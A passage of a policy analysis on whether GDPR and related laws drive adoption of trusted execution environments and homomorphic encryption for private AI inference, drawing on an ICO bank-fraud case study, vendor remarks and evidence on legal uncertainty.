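The Confidential Computing Consortium, whose members sell TEE hardware and services, presents TEEs as a way to keep data confidential under Article 5 of the GDPR, build in data protection under Article 25, reduce risk in an Article 35 assessment and avoid having to notify people of a breach under Article 34. It also argues that Article 32 "implicitly calls for protecting data during active processing".

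Much of this accurately describes what a TEE can contribute, but a hospital can also meet Article 32 in other ways. The consortium makes its strongest claim about transfers, arguing that TEEs keep data secure even if foreign authorities try to obtain it. But a TEE abroad probably does not meet the EDPB's conditions, so a client that relied on this argument could breach the transfer rules.

The evidence is stronger in cases where contracts do not solve the problem. The ICO's *Case study*, written with the HE vendor Duality Technologies, describes a consortium of banks and law enforcement agencies that want to ask one another about suspected fraudsters. If a bank sent its competitors a customer's name in readable form, all of them could come to suspect an innocent person. In the case study's system, the bank encrypts the name with HE, the other members compare it with their records without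 decrypting it, and a central hub combines their encrypted answers into a risk score that only the first bank can read.

The ICO concludes that HE helps the consortium to meet its duties on security and data protection by design. The law gives the members a reason to buy the technology, which makes possible an exchange they might otherwise have had to avoid. Their queries are also simple enough to run under HE at a tolerable speed. By contrast, a hospital that wants summaries of its letters can lawfully send them under an ordinary contract, and HE is too slow for the task.

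Regulators' guidance can also help sales. Hughes, a vendor, told BigDATAwire (2024) that buyers often ask what regulators think of the technology, and that official guidance "continues to give us traction". He had an interest in sounding confident and predicted much more adoption that year, but his remark is plausible because buyers who fear a regulator will want to know that it approves. The remark also suggests that guidance reassures buyers who are already interested, which is a weaker effect than creating the interest.

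The hospital study is therefore the strongest support for the view that regulation drives adoption. It shows that a well-defined legal benefit can spread a security technology within a few years if the technology is affordable and ready to use. Private inference has some of the legal benefits, but only TEEs are close to being affordable and ready to use.

### The case that legal uncertainty slows adoption

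Other observers think the laws would encourage these technologies if their rules were clearer. The Lisbon Council, a think tank in Brussels, argues in *Privacy Enhancing Technologies* (2026) that firms need legal certainty before they invest in advanced safeguards. It points out that the criteria for treating data as no longer personal remain unclear and that the law does not recognise specific technologies or standards. It also describes a lack of trust between large technology firms and regulators.

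Whether ciphertext is personal data is disputed, and German and Swedish regulators view TEEs differently, so a client cannot predict how much credit it will get for the extra expense of private inference. In a survey by Franke and colleagues, which Ayalon and colleagues cite, open-source developers named unclear requirements among the most common difficulties with the GDPR.

A flexible rule did not stop American hospitals from adopting encryption, which was cheap and easy to obtain. Much like Article 32, federal security rules let them decide whether to encrypt patient data after assessing their own risks. By 2008, 57% of the hospitals in Miller and Tucker's data used encryption.

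Legal uncertainty also cannot explain the main obstacles to private inference. HE is equally slow in every country, and clients anywhere can use a commercial model in a TEE only if its owner offers it that way. Clear rules have not removed these obstacles either. The US rule on bulk data and California's law on damages both give clear credit for encryption, but choosing another provider or redacting the data usually costs less.

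Legal uncertainty probably matters most for TEEs, which are affordable enough for a modest legal benefit to tip the decision. Nobody has measured this effect, and Johnson's (2024) review of economic research on the GDPR still listed privacy-enhancing technologies as a topic for economists to study. The EU's reform or a court ruling could make the effect measurable if it changed the rules for some providers and not others, as the state breach laws did for hospitals.

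Clearer rules would not necessarily help companies that sell private inference. The EDPB's draft guidelines, if adopted unchanged, would make clear that these companies still need an Article 28 contract when the data is encrypted.
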